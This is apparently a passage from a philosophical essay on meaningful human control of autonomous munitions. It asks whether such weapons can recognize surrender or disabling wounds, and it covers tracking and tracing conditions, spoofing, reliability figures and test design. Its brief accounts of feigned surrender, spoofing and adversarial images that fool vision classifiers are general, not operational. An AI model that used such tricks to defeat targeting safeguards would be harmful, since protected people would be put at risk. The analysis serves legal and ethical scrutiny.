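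Veluwenkamp finds that "reason" is ambiguous in this framework. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favor of an act, whether or not anyone is aware of it. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act. On the account he uses, it combines a belief and a desire. In his example, Alida takes an umbrella because she believes it will rain and does not want to get wet. If it is not going to rain, she has a motivating reason to take the umbrella but no normative one. Intentions and plans are states of mind, so a system that tracked them would follow what people want and believe even when those people are mistaken.

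Veluwenkamp argues that systems should track normative reasons. He draws on the theories of responsibility that the framework comes from, which deny that a drug addict with irresistible desires is in control. She acts on motivating reasons, since she wants the high and believes the drug will give it to her, but she cannot act on the good reasons she has to stop. Control in these theories must therefore mean responsiveness to normative reasons. Veluwenkamp keeps the proximity scale but would use it to rank facts, which can be proximal or distal just as intentions can.

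Many of the reasons for or against a strike are available before launch. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes mission command, which NATO has adopted as its command philosophy. A commander tells subordinates the purpose of an operation and the result he wants, sets limits, and lets them decide how to proceed. The officer in the gun crew example can settle the aim of the patrol in this way before the munition takes off. He can apply his rules of engagement, the orders that say when troops may use force and against whom, by choosing the target profile and the patrol area. At launch he can also weigh the military gain against the civilian harm he expects, though his estimate may be out of date by the third hour.

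B's surrender is hard to place on the scale because it combines a distal norm with a proximal fact. The norm that protects him, found in Article 41 and the custom behind it, is far older than this patrol. The fact that brings him under it arises when he throws his rifle away and raises his hands, perhaps seconds before a strike, and it then overrides the order to attack armed soldiers. The officer could not have included this fact in his calculations about the mission, and it would not have belonged there anyway, because no military gain would make killing B permissible.

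A corporal ordered to clear a trench needs no new orders when a man in it surrenders, because he can see the surrender and already knows the norm against attacking people who surrender. Hepworth and colleagues think that "meaningful human control" is too narrow an idea for military robots because it assumes machines with little autonomy and commanders who micro-manage them. They prefer meaningful human *command*, and they note that the UN expert group has also moved away from the older phrase, to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". But a commander can leave the details to a subordinate only if the subordinate can notice what matters, and Hepworth and colleagues say that machines can meet several principles of mission command only in some contexts.

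### The surrender test

The surrender test applies the tracking condition to the duty to spare people who are *hors de combat*:

1. The duty not to attack a person who is *hors de combat* is a relevant moral reason.
2. The duty to spare a particular person can arise after activation.
3. A system tracks a reason only if its behavior changes when the reason is present.
4. A weapon with a fixed target profile does not change its behavior when a person becomes *hors de combat*.
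5. So a weapon with a fixed target profile fails to track this reason.

The conclusion follows from premises 3 and 4 alone. Premise 1 explains why the failure matters, and premise 2 explains why the officer cannot make up for it by checking who is in the area before launch.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven raise an objection to the claim that the duty is relevant. They imagine a commander who knows that her weapon cannot comply with the law of war and uses it in an unlawful attack to gain an advantage. They say that this weapon satisfies the tracking condition, because it responds to her reasons, bad as they are, and to the features of the environment that she cares about. They hold that meaningful human control is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally acceptable. By the same logic, a munition that ignores surrender satisfies the tracking condition if the officer does not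 care whether anyone surrenders.

This would make the tracking condition easiest to meet for those who care least about the law. The same munition would fail it when used by an officer who wanted to spare B and pass when used by a ruthless one. On Veluwenkamp's reading, B's surrender counts against killing him whatever the officer wants, so the ruthless officer's system fails too. That officer is still fully to blame for what it does, because he understood the weapon and chose to use it.

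Veluwenkamp's reading faces a problem if normative reasons are the same for everyone, as some moral theories, such as classical utilitarianism, hold. The reasons a system tracks would then belong no more to the officer than to the munition's designer, so tracking them could not show which person is responsible. Veluwenkamp thinks the best solution is to determine responsibility by the tracing condition alone. This does not affect the surrender test, which checks whether the system responded to B's surrender, not who is responsible for his death.

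Someone might also object to premise 2 that the duty does not arise after activation. The officer knew before launch that soldiers who surrender must be spared, and a programmer could have written the general rule "spare those who surrender" into the software, much as she might program the munition to return when its battery runs low.

But the general rule applies only if someone has surrendered, and something must still establish that he has. The munition can measure its battery, but if it can otherwise sense only heat and metal, it can't detect a surrender and will behave exactly the same with the rule as without it. The duty was known before launch, but applying it to B requires recognizing on the spot what he has done. If the munition's sensors and software can do this, the objector is right that it can follow the rule, but then it no longer fits the profile in premise 4. Whether a programmed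 reaction to a signal is real receptivity is a further question.

Premise 3 may seem too strict. Fischer and Ravizza require a regular pattern of receptivity, and they allow that everyone makes some mistakes. A munition might stay inside its patrol area, avoid marked hospitals and tell tanks from buses, so one gap in its abilities may not seem enough to count against it.

Todd and Tognazzini raise the same kind of problem about people. They imagine Tony, who can recognize everyone's pain except yours as a reason not to slap them. He slaps you to amuse a friend. His mechanism seems regular enough to satisfy Fischer and Ravizza, but it seems unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason he could not recognize. Fischer and Ravizza could reply that someone who recognizes pain as a reason in one person must be able to recognize it in others. But the problem returns if Tony cannot recognize any pain-based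 reasons but recognizes every other kind. Todd and Tognazzini prefer to solve it by also requiring that the mechanism be receptive to the actual reason in the case. There must be some possible situation in which the same mechanism operates, the same reason is present and the agent recognizes it.

This requirement is modest. A munition that can usually recognize raised hands meets it even if thick smoke hides B's, because it could have recognized the same reason in clear air. A munition that senses only heat and metal fails, because it could not recognize B's surrender in any weather. Like Tony in the revised example, it cannot recognize a whole type of reason, and its success with hospitals does not help B. The requirement sets no minimum success rate, so a weapon that recognized one surrender in a hundred would meet it too. Deciding whether such a weapon is good enough requires the kind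 of threshold that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention.

Premise 4 can look false in the gun crew example. Because Sparrow's rule requires both heat and a gun, the munition will not attack B if he throws his rifle several meters away. So its behavior changes when he surrenders.

The munition's output changes for the wrong reason, as the wolf classifier's did. The munition responds to the distance between a warm body and a gun, which is only sometimes a sign of surrender and doesn't show whether a man is unconscious.

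An engineer might add raised hands and motionless bodies to the profile. Such a weapon could still pass the test, depending on how it behaved in pairs of cases that differed only in whether the person was *hors de combat*. That behavior would depend on what its sensors could detect.

### The weapon or the whole system

The surrender test assesses a weapon, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the tracking condition to a whole system, including operators and their interfaces. A weapon that fails the test on its own may therefore belong to a system that passes. Suppose a sergeant watching the munition's video feed sees B raise his hands and aborts the attack. The munition still detects only heat and metal, but the system's behavior has changed because B surrendered. The sergeant made the system receptive to the surrender, and the abort link let it react.

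The sergeant's presence does not guarantee this. He may see B's hands clearly but be unable to abort because the enemy is jamming the link, or he may have a working abort button but see B only as a dot on a map. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that having a person "in the loop" is not enough, because that person may lack the information or the options to influence the outcome. If the sergeant is watching twenty munitions at once, he may have both in principle and still fail to notice B.

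The system also needs to be more reactive than Fischer and Ravizza require a person to be. They want to know whether someone is responsible, and weak reactivity is enough for blame. A sergeant who sees B's hands and lets the attack continue out of spite is therefore responsible. But the system he belongs to has failed to track B's surrender, because it needed to stop and instead behaved as it would have if B had gone on fighting.

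One could extend the system further, to include the lawyers who drafted the rules of engagement and the engineers who designed the munition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a system can be under meaningful human control even if it does not always track its operator's reasons, as long as it sufficiently tracks those of others in the chain, such as designers or legislators. They also accept changing the environment rather than the machine, as when a city gives self-driving cars their own lanes because the cars cannot safely deal with cyclists. Similarly, one might say that the system responded to the duty when the officer chose a stretch of front where he thought surrender was unlikely.

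Roorda argued in 2016 that an autonomous weapon can remain under sufficient control without an operator during the attack if commanders have followed a proper targeting procedure such as NATO's. Peter Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons, holds that a person must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who report this dispute, agree with Roorda that control does not require a person to be near the attack in space or time. But they doubt that existing procedures are enough, because commanders may not understand such complex weapons well enough to judge where they can be used. They concluded in 2018 that a robot that could start attacks without supervision in an unstructured environment would not be under meaningful human control, though they left open that future weapons might be.

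Adding people to the system helps B only if what he does in the third hour can affect one of them, or a device they have provided. The lawyers and engineers finished their work before he raised his hands. They and the officer could take the general duty into account, but none of them could respond to the fact that B had surrendered. Their care might make the munition less likely to encounter a surrendering soldier. Torpedoes and mines also raise the question of how far such care can make up for the missing response.

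### Passing tracing and failing tracking

Suppose the officer is thoroughly trained on the munition. He knows that it attacks any warm body with a gun nearby, and that it cannot recognize a surrender or tell an unconscious man from one lying in wait. He also knows that others will hold him responsible for what it does. He launches it anyway, nobody supervises it, and in the third hour it kills A.

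The tracing condition is satisfied because the officer understood both the munition and his own position. The tracking condition is not satisfied because neither the munition nor any person responded to A's incapacity. The system would have done the same if A had been awake and firing. The officer's knowledge of the munition's limits does not remove them. Tony's blindness to your pain seems to excuse him, but the munition's blindness to incapacity does not excuse the officer, who knew about that limit when he launched. This makes him morally answerable for the risk he took, even if he did not know enough about A to have committed a war crime.

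Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven see tracing as a way to have people in place who are able and motivated to prevent bad outcomes, not only as a way to find someone to blame. The officer could have prevented A's death by keeping the munition on the ground or by having someone watch its video feed. Once it was flying unsupervised, his sense of responsibility could no longer affect what happened to A.

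A system can also pass tracking and fail tracing. Suppose a munition reliably recognizes surrender and incapacity. The officer who launches it accepts responsibility for its use and trusts it completely, but has never learned how it works. Its engineers know that it sometimes fails in fog, but they assume that the army will answer for how it is used. On a clear day it spares both A and B. If it kills B on a foggy day, nobody involved both knew about the fault and accepted responsibility.

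## Recognizing a surrender or a disabling wound

To spare A and B for the right reason, the munition would have to detect that A was unconscious and that B had surrendered. B gives a conspicuous signal, but the munition could infer A's condition only from how he looks.

### What people are doing

Sparrow argues that machines have more trouble recognizing what people are doing than what they are. A warship, a radar station or a fighter aircraft has distinctive, stable features that software can search for. A soldier who surrenders drops his weapon, comes out of cover and puts his hands up. To detect this, a weapon has to track changes in one person's posture and position over several seconds. A single image of a man with his arms in the air would not show whether he had just thrown away a rifle or was handing a crate to someone above him.

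In 2015 Sparrow wrote that even the best computer vision systems could not reliably recognize objects in real time from a moving machine, in natural light and varied surroundings. He expected recognizing surrender to remain difficult for robots for perhaps several decades, but not forever, because a sufficiently advanced machine could in principle do whatever people can.

His judgment about objects is out of date. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues report in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* that processors small and cheap enough for a drone can now run software that finds and labels objects. They write that Avengers, a Ukrainian defense ministry platform, uses footage from many drones to identify 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week. They also report that the best systems often beat people at specific image tasks when the test images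 closely resemble the training images.

They also warn that performance can fall quickly when the two differ. This is probably a bigger problem for recognizing surrender than for recognizing tanks. An army can collect thousands of pictures of an enemy tank from every angle, but footage of people surrendering is much scarcer, and people surrender in every kind of uniform, light and terrain.

### Reading an intention

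Sparrow's other reason for pessimism is that the signs of surrender vary between countries and types of unit, and the two sides in a war may understand them differently. Better cameras would not remove this problem. He concludes that recognizing surrender means recognizing intentions, and he identifies three in the act of surrendering.

A soldier who surrenders intends to stop fighting and put himself under the enemy's control. He also intends to signal this to others, and to do so clearly enough that missing it would be negligent or unreasonable. A soldier who quietly lays down his rifle at the bottom of a trench may have decided to stop fighting, but he has not told anybody. A soldier who throws his rifle away in the open and raises both arms is making sure that no one who is looking could reasonably claim not to have understood.

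Sparrow includes the last intention because he thinks surrender is partly "performative", the philosopher J. L. Austin's term for utterances that bring about the thing they mention. For example, saying "I promise" in the right circumstances makes a promise. In the same way, if B really means to stop fighting, his signal is the surrender itself, not just evidence of it, and it turns him from a lawful target into a protected person. Because the signal changes whether other people may attack him, it has to be hard to overlook.

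People are good at inferring intentions from behavior, which Sparrow attributes to millions of years of primate evolution. He thinks it will be extremely hard to build a machine that does this nearly as well.

In *Beyond the Ban*, Trabucco and Heller think this kind of difficulty is exaggerated. Replying to Umbrello and Wood, they argue that a weapon can detect surrender without any sensitivity to context, because it only has to recognize actions that clearly express an intention to surrender, such as raising a white flag or throwing up one's hands. They expect machines to be able to do this eventually, if they cannot already.

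The disagreement depends on what "clearly" means. Article 41 doesn't list the gestures that count as surrender, so a weapon can't just look for those on a list. If a squad stacks its rifles in the road and sits down with its back to them, any soldier watching would understand the surrender, but a program that looks for white flags and raised hands would not detect it. The squad has still expressed its intention clearly, because clarity presumably depends on what a reasonable observer would understand, not on what a programmer thought of in advance. Trabucco and Heller are probably right that a short list would cover most surrenders by infantry, but it would leave out some people whom the law protects.

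### Feigned surrender and spoofing

A soldier may also raise his hands as a trick. Sparrow holds that attackers may sometimes fire on people who appear to be surrendering when it is reasonable to conclude they are pretending. A weapon would then have to distinguish a real intention to surrender from a feigned one, which is much harder than recognizing the signal.

The law may require less than this. Read literally, Article 41 does not require a weapon to judge whether B is sincere. The weapon could spare everyone who gives the signal and attack again only after a hostile act.

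Sparrow accepts that a weapon could plausibly recognize a trick in which a unit signals surrender, then opens fire as soon as the weapon breaks off its attack. He is more worried about the same unit signaling surrender again. To attack it, the weapon would have to be very confident that the unit meant the earlier signal to deceive and is trying to deceive again now. Perhaps one man fired the first time without the others knowing, and now all of them want to give up.

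Soldiers could also fool the weapon by raising their hands whenever it came near and going back to their guns when it left. Sparrow calls this spoofing. It would be illegal, but it might go unpunished unless the weapon recorded or transmitted what happened. If someone shot the weapon down before it could send anything, no evidence would survive.

Soldiers who surrender sincerely might behave similarly. Sparrow thinks that soldiers who have surrendered to a munition may take up arms again after a reasonable time if no troops are nearby to take them prisoner. An army that knows this may come to treat every surrender to a machine as a trick, which he says would be disastrous. Real and feigned surrenders would then differ only in the soldiers' intentions when they raised their hands, which an overhead camera cannot record.

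### Tanks, ships and submarines

Some military units have more standard ways to surrender. Sparrow explains that tank crews typically turn the turret backward, open the hatches and climb on top of the tank or stand beside it. A submarine crew announces surrender by underwater telephone, or surfaces, flies a white flag, and gathers on deck or takes to the boats. Warships use flags and lights, which machines could already interpret reasonably well in 2015. He thinks robots could plausibly recognize surrender accurately in these kinds of combat.

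These signals are easier to recognize partly because the objects are large and there are few signals to distinguish. They are also harder to fake. A submarine that surfaces gives up its concealment and cannot dive while its crew is standing on the deck, whereas a rifleman can lower his hands and pick up his rifle in a few seconds.

Even so, a machine could misread parts of the signal. Tanks often drive long distances by road with the gun facing the rear, and crews ride on the outside when they feel safe. An open hatch or a reversed turret means little on its own, so the weapon would have to detect the whole combination. Sparrow admits that standard signals do not solve the problem of feigned surrender.

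He thinks the problem hardly exists in combat between aircraft, because there is no widely agreed way to surrender, although some authorities mention waggling the wings. He considers infantry and irregular fighters in towns or jungle the hardest case, because they have no standard equipment to signal with and are often partly hidden.

### The wounded send no signal

With A, the weapon does not have to interpret an intention, so the problems of convention and sincerity do not arise. But it has to establish that he cannot defend himself, and its sensors can measure only outward signs of this, many of which also appear in people who are able to fight.

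An unconscious man lies still, but so do sleeping men, dead men and snipers. Posture helps a little, since twisted limbs suggest a fall, while a rifle in line with the body and elbows pushed forward suggest someone taking aim. But the two can look alike from directly above when a bush hides half the body. Blood may be visible in daylight unless clothing or mud hides it, but a thermal camera detects it only while it is warmer or colder than the ground. Body heat is even less useful, because an unconscious man is about as warm as an alert one and a body stays warm for some time after death.

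*A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023), which proposes protective signs that machines could read, acknowledges that a fully autonomous weapon would have the difficult task of recognizing surrendering, wounded and unarmed people by itself and distinguishing them from soldiers waiting in ambush.

Someone playing dead copies most of these signs. A wounded man who can still shoot may be bleeding heavily and unable to stand, so a system that had learned to associate blood and collapse with incapacity would spare him even if he was reloading.

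A cautious designer could program the munition to hold its fire whenever a person had been motionless for several minutes and was not pointing a weapon at anything. This would protect A. Enemy soldiers would soon learn to lie still when they heard the munition, but they would not be shooting at anyone while they did. Sparrow makes a similar point about weapons that attack only troops who are firing. Soldiers could lawfully stop firing to avoid them, and a weapon that silenced the enemy just by loitering would have considerable military value. But such a weapon could not attack troops who were maneuvering or had taken up important positions without firing. Similarly, the rule about motionless people would protect a sniper waiting for the infantry to arrive.

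### What researchers have tested

No public test seems to measure how well any weapon, or any vision system meant for one, recognizes people who are surrendering. The closest experiments come from medicine and rescue work.

Ahmad, Pina and colleagues (2026), in *ATRACT*, built a system to help medics decide which casualties need attention first. A small commercial drone filmed healthy cadets from above as they acted out six scripted behaviors. Four represented injuries: a hurt arm, a hurt head, a limp, and walking and then collapsing. The other two, crawling and running, represented uninjured soldiers. Each cadet wore a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing rate, posture and movement. Because the cadets were healthy, the researchers altered their vital-sign readings with a generative model trained on the records of more than 90 intensive-care patients. They matched the arm injury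 to bleeding, the head injury to brain injury and the collapse to cardiac arrest.

The system classified 85.7% of the actions correctly. If all six were equally common, guessing would give about 17%. This is a respectable result for triage, where a medic reviews the output and makes the decision, but it is limited evidence about whether a munition could recognize A. An attacker would have no chest-strap data from enemy soldiers, and Ahmad and colleagues call visual evidence alone "brittle" when a drone films from above and people are partly hidden or blurred by motion.

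Their categories also differ from the legal ones. A limping soldier with a rifle is a lawful target. Crawling counts as uninjured in the experiment, although a man with two broken legs might crawl. The six behaviors don't include lying unconscious from the start, which is how the munition would find A if it arrived a minute after the shell. Ahmad and colleagues mention recent work on detecting heartbeat and breathing without contact. This could help separate the living from the dead, but detecting a heartbeat doesn't show that a person is unable to fight.

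Real footage is hard to get, so researchers often use substitutes. *UAV-Enhanced Combination to Application* (2024) presents a set of training images made by pasting human figures in various poses onto drone pictures of disaster scenes. The images are meant to help software find people, which a weapon would have to do before it could judge anyone's condition.

Gesture recognition has produced much higher figures. *Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation based on Deep Learning* (2021) reports 99.09% accuracy on test data for a system that lets people signal to a rescue drone, for instance by waving for help. Although waving is close to raising one's hands, this result doesn't show that recognizing surrender is nearly solved, because such figures depend heavily on how researchers divide their data. If they split frames from the same videos at random between training and testing,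 the same people appear in both, in almost the same positions. The score then shows that the software can recognize those people's gestures, but a weapon would encounter only people it was not trained on. People calling a rescue drone also use a gesture that its designers chose, which people trying to surrender may not do.

Newer vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in words, could avoid the problem of a fixed list. An engineer could ask such a model whether the people in a picture appear to be giving up, and it might recognize that the squad that stacked its rifles was surrendering. Researchers have started to build tests for these models in related areas. *A doctrine-grounded visual question answering dataset for Tactical Combat Casualty Care* (2026) pairs images with questions based on military guidelines for treating the wounded in combat. A model could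 do well on questions about treatment and still be unable to tell from the air whether a man is unconscious. These models also sometimes report objects that are not in the picture, and a false report of a rifle beside B could get him killed.

One commercial claim comes closer to the problem of people whose status changes. In *Eyes at the Edge*, an Inside Unmanned Systems interview about the targeting software Athena AI, company representative Bornstein says Australian government scientists assessed the software in an exercise that included civilians and protected persons "changing roles dynamically". But this is the company's own description, and the exercise involved soldiers who direct air strikes and could question the software's output.

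### Machines designed to hold fire

Commentators often say that South Korea's SGR-A1, a sentry gun developed for the border with North Korea, treats raised arms as a sign of surrender. The claim seems to come from product descriptions, and nobody appears to have published a test of how often the gun recognizes the gesture correctly. The border makes the task easier, because the gun stays in one place and watches the same strip of land, which almost nobody may enter. A munition over the gun crew's trench would have to recognize the gesture from a moving camera, among people it had no earlier images of.

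The roboticist Ronald Arkin has proposed a more general solution, an "ethical governor". This software checks each lethal action a robot proposes against constraints from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, written in formal logic, and permits only actions that satisfy them. Like any programmed rule about surrender, it helps B only if another part of the system can detect that he has surrendered, which Sparrow thinks is very hard.

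Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, call Arkin's approach "maximally-just" because the machine has to reason about everything that is ethically permissible, including whether civilian harm is proportionate. They propose a simpler "minimally-just" weapon with a short, hard-coded list of things it must not hit, such as the red cross, protected sites and signals of surrender. People select the target in the usual way, and the weapon aborts if it unexpectedly detects something on the list.

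This design is attractive because it can stop an attack but never start one. If it fails to recognize a surrender, the result is the same as with an ordinary missile, provided the people choosing targets stay as careful as before. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe how operators can come to rely on an automated system and fail to act because it gave no warning. The comparison also depends on a person having chosen the target. If the munition over the gun crew used the same software and failed to recognize B's surrender, it would kill a man whom nobody had selected.

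Galliott and Scholz consider whether enemies could deceive such a weapon. They reply that it reacts only to protected signs that the planners did not expect. If planners know that an enemy has painted a false red cross on an ammunition store, they can deal with it before launch. This reply works for buildings but not for surrender, because nobody can know in advance which soldiers will raise their hands. Any soldier could therefore stop the weapon by doing so.

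Galliott and Scholz also discuss images altered to fool software. In one experiment, a classifier labeled every stop sign with markings resembling wear and tear as a 45-mph speed limit sign. Another team tested similar signs on detectors, which must first find the sign in a larger scene, and the detectors identified every sign correctly. The second team explained that the first had cropped the signs perfectly by hand before classification. Galliott and Scholz conclude that it is hard to imagine a trick that would defeat a detector at every distance and angle and in every light, though they call for more research. They wrote this in 2018 and reported no test of their own design. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues still list deliberately altered images among the weaknesses of these systems.

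### How reliable a weapon must be

Soldiers also shoot people who have surrendered. Sparrow therefore asks how well a weapon must perform before its mistakes stop being a special objection to using it, and describes three possible standards.

The lowest is the empirical standard of human warfighters, which a weapon meets if it recognizes surrender about as well as soldiers do in the field. Arkin defends this standard for the choice of targets in general. But soldiers are sometimes negligent, and some do not bother to check whether the enemy has surrendered. The reasonable expectation standard therefore requires a weapon to do as well as soldiers who make every reasonable effort to find out. The highest standard requires near-perfect recognition.

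Sparrow argues that people who justify the laws of war by their consequences should favor the empirical standard, since a machine that meets it would make war no worse and one that exceeds it would save lives. People who think, as Kant did, that we have duties to each individual should ask for at least the reasonable expectation standard, because sending a machine instead of a rifleman does not reduce what we owe B.

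The argument for requiring near perfection is that the reasonable expectation standard confuses what we blame people for with what they must do. We may forgive a soldier who shot a surrendered man despite trying hard not to, but he still had a duty not to attack him. We make allowances for soldiers because human senses and attention are limited, whereas there is no obvious upper limit on how well machines could perform. Sparrow thinks this argument is more contentious but defensible, and he does not choose between the standards.

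Article 41 is closest to the reasonable expectation standard because it uses the words "should be recognized". *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that critics of autonomous weapons misunderstand the principle of distinction, and it objects to the standard they apply. The principle includes no success rate.

What counts as a reasonable effort may also differ for a machine. According to Trabucco and Heller's summary, the advantages Arkin claims for robots include having no instinct for self-preservation and being able to gather more information about a target even if this gets them destroyed. A frightened soldier who fires at a half-seen figure has an excuse that a munition lacks. If the munition could have circled once more to look at B's hands, we could reasonably expect it to have done so.

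Trabucco and Heller think the debate pays too much attention to the failings of machines and too little to those of soldiers. They cite research showing that noise, heat, lack of sleep and fear all impair performance, and that people holding a gun are more likely to mistake what other people are holding for guns. They also note that friendly fire caused 24% of American casualties in the 1991 Gulf War and destroyed 27 of the 35 armored vehicles the Americans lost. Machines don't get tired or frightened, so they may eventually do better.

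The Gulf War figures give friendly fire as a share of American losses, which was bound to be high because the Iraqis destroyed so few American vehicles. They do not measure how often gunners misidentified the vehicles they saw, and they do not cover surrender. Trabucco and Heller acknowledge that nobody has systematically compared soldiers and machines. They call for researchers to break each legal duty into specific mental tasks and test both soldiers and machines on them.

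Experiments by Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues show how part of this could work. In 2024 they asked two groups of Australian cadets, 54 and then 27, to watch video clips through a simulated gunsight and decide whether to shoot the person who appeared. The clips varied in details such as whether the person held a rifle or a camera, and whether a computer label identified the scene correctly, incorrectly or not at all. The labels did not significantly affect the cadets' choices in these fairly simple scenes, but groups this small could miss a modest effect. Nobody in the clips surrendered. Adding people with raised hands would give a first estimate of how well humans recognize surrender, although cadets at a computer are under much less stress than soldiers in a trench.

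### A recognizer with a 95% success rate

*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* objects to treating reliability as a simple, easily derived measure. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a weapon assesses 1,000 people as possible targets, of whom 20 are *hors de combat*. Its recognizer correctly spares 95% of these 20 and wrongly spares 2% of the other 980. Now suppose the same weapon is sent to a collapsing front, where 200 of the 1,000 are *hors de combat*.

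| | 20 protected | 200 protected |
|---|---|---|
| Protected people spared | 19 | 190 |
| Protected people attacked | 1 | 10 |
| Lawful targets spared | about 20 | 16 |
| Share of those spared who are protected | about half | 92% |
| Share of all decisions that are correct | 97.9% | 97.4% |

The recognizer is equally good in both settings, but it allows ten times as many wrongful attacks at the collapsing front. Its overall accuracy hardly changes, and is misleading because in the first setting a weapon that ignored surrender and attacked everyone would decide correctly 98% of the time, slightly more often than the recognizer.

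A commander in the first setting might complain that half the people the weapon spares are lawful targets. Suppose engineers respond by requiring stronger evidence before the weapon holds fire, so that it wrongly spares only 0.5% of lawful targets but recognizes only 80% of protected people. It now attacks about 15 more lawful targets, but also three more protected people. If the army keeps this threshold when the front collapses, the weapon will attack 40 protected people instead of 10.

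Spoofing would make the commander's complaint stronger. If 100 of the 980 lawful targets in the first setting pretended to surrender, and the original recognizer spared 95 of them, only about one in seven of the people it spared would be protected. It would have detected the pretenders' raised hands correctly, but the pressure to make it spare fewer people would grow, putting soldiers who honestly surrender at greater risk.

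The 95% figure could also hide a difference between people like A and people like B. Suppose half of the 200 protected people are surrendering and half are unconscious, and the recognizer detects 99% of the surrenders but only 91% of the wounds. Its average is still 95%, but nine of the ten people it wrongly attacks are unconscious.

If soldiers in the field would attack three of the original 20 protected people and the weapon attacks one, the weapon easily passes the empirical standard. But if the weapon is so cheap that the army uses it to assess 5,000 people instead of 1,000, with the same proportion protected, it will attack five protected people. Someone who cares about consequences should count all five, and also whatever the extra attacks achieve.

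Finally, testers have to measure how often the weapon recognizes a surrender. If they staged 20 surrenders and it recognized 19, the measured rate would be 95%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 75% to nearly 100%. To be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one surrender in a hundred, they would need about 300 independent trials with no misses. Showing the same for smoke and for darkness would take another 300 trials each.

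## Whether detecting a signal is responding to a reason

Suppose engineers build a munition that detects raised hands in any light and on people in any uniform, and spares everyone who raises both hands. It would spare B, but that wouldn't settle whether it had recognized a reason not to attack him or only reacted to the shape of his raised hands.

### Conforming, tracking and acting for a reason

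A system conforms to a reason when it does what the reason calls for, no matter why. If the munition's battery fails just before it reaches B, the munition conforms to the duty to spare him. A system tracks a reason when its behavior depends, across a range of cases, on whether the reason is present.

An agent acts for a reason when that reason moves him. Veluwenkamp gives the example of someone who plays padel, a racket sport, because he believes it is healthy. If it is healthy, he believes a fact that counts in favor of playing, and he acts for a good reason. A rifleman who lowers his rifle because he correctly believes that B has surrendered also acts for a good reason.

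A soldier can detect surrender reliably without sparing people for the right reason, and vice versa. Suppose a private would happily shoot prisoners, but his sergeant punishes anyone who does. The private watches carefully for signs of surrender and never shoots anyone who gives one. He detects surrender better than most soldiers, but he spares people out of fear. His short-sighted comrade sincerely cares about sparing people who surrender. When someone nearby raises his hands, the comrade spares him for the right reason, although he would have missed the same gesture at a hundred meters.

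The surrender test requires only tracking, so it needs evidence about how a weapon behaves when the circumstances change.

### Varying the signal

Testers could apply Fischer and Ravizza's receptivity test to the munition by changing the signal in some cases and its meaning in others. The table shows how a munition would perform if it spared anyone with two raised hands and attacked every other soldier.

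| What the soldier does | Lawful target? | Munition's response |
|---|---|---|
| Drops his rifle and raises both hands | No | Spares him |
| Walks out of the trench holding a white cloth at his waist | No | Attacks |
| Throws his rifle away and lies face down with his arms spread | No | Attacks |
| Shouts that he gives up while pressing on a friend's wound | No, if the attacker can hear him | Attacks |
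| Throws his rifle away and runs to a machine gun | Yes | Attacks |
| Reaches up with both hands to take an ammunition crate | Yes | Spares him |
| Holds his rifle above the trench wall and fires blindly | Yes | Spares him |

The munition responds correctly in two of the seven cases. It attacks three people who have surrendered and spares two who are still fighting. It would score perfectly in a trial that used only the gesture in the first row, so success in such a trial would be weak evidence that it tracks surrender.

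A better munition would still make mistakes, and their pattern would matter as well as their number. If it recognized every surrender in clear air but fewer as smoke thickened, an outsider would understand that the smoke was blocking its view. If it recognized a man kneeling on both knees but not a man kneeling on one, it would resemble the concert-ticket buyer who balks at $5 million but not at $6 million. It would probably have learned to detect a leg position rather than surrender.

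The engineers should not know in advance which gestures the testers will use, or they could add them to the list. The testers also need a standard for unfamiliar gestures. They could show the same scenes to soldiers and record how many recognize a surrender. If nearly all the soldiers recognize a surrender and the munition does not, the munition missed a clear surrender.

The testers could also check what the system learns from a mistake. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that useful military robots should be able to interpret human blame and respond to it. Suppose the testers tell the munition that it was wrong to attack the man lying face down. A soldier told this would also hold his fire the next time someone sat down with his back turned, because he would understand what the two cases had in common. A system that corrected only its response to people lying face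 down would not have understood the connection.

Passing would show that the munition tracks surrender under the conditions tested, which is what the surrender test requires in B's case. It would not show that the munition could recognize A's condition, because A gives no signal. It also would not show how the munition would perform against an enemy who studied how to fool it.

Passing the test would also leave open whether the munition treats surrender as a reason. Suppose an officer reversed one line of its software, so that it attacked only people who had surrendered. It would still recognize every gesture in the table as well as before, but would now kill the person making it. The munition detects that B has surrendered, but the people who wrote its rule decided that this fact counts against attacking him.

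Sparrow's *Robots and Respect* (2016) rejects the idea that correct behavior is enough to make a machine ethical. He calls ethics "a realm of meanings". To judge whether a killing is murder, one must understand concepts such as intention, rights, legitimacy and justice. Even rules that separated murder from every other killing would not capture why murder is evil, which depends on its place in a wider network of moral and emotional responses. He thinks only a deep-seated behaviorism makes it seem that good programming could produce an ethical machine that was not a full moral agent.

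This is a good objection to calling the munition ethical, but it does not undermine the varied-signal test, which measures whether the munition's behavior depends on surrender. If Sparrow is right that recognizing surrender requires understanding intentions, machines without that understanding should fail on unfamiliar gestures, and the test would show whether they do.

### Systems that can state the reason

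Unlike a shape detector, a language model can produce an explanation for sparing someone. Given a description of B, it might output that he has surrendered and that attacking him would be unlawful. The system might not recognize the reason, even though this output suggests that it does.

However, the description already states the facts that a munition in the field would have to extract from a moving image, such as that a soldier has thrown away his rifle and raised his hands. A correct answer shows only that the model can apply the law to stated facts, as a law student does in an exam.

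A study of how language or vision-language models judge law-of-war cases would therefore need to separate several abilities. Researchers could build pairs of cases that differ in one relevant fact. In one pair, a soldier lying beside his rifle is either unconscious or awake and reaching for it. In another, a man parachutes either from a burning aircraft or with an airborne unit. A model should get credit only when it judges both cases in a pair correctly. A model that always advised against attacking would judge about half the cases correctly but none of the pairs. Random guessing would get about half the cases and a quarter of the pairs right.

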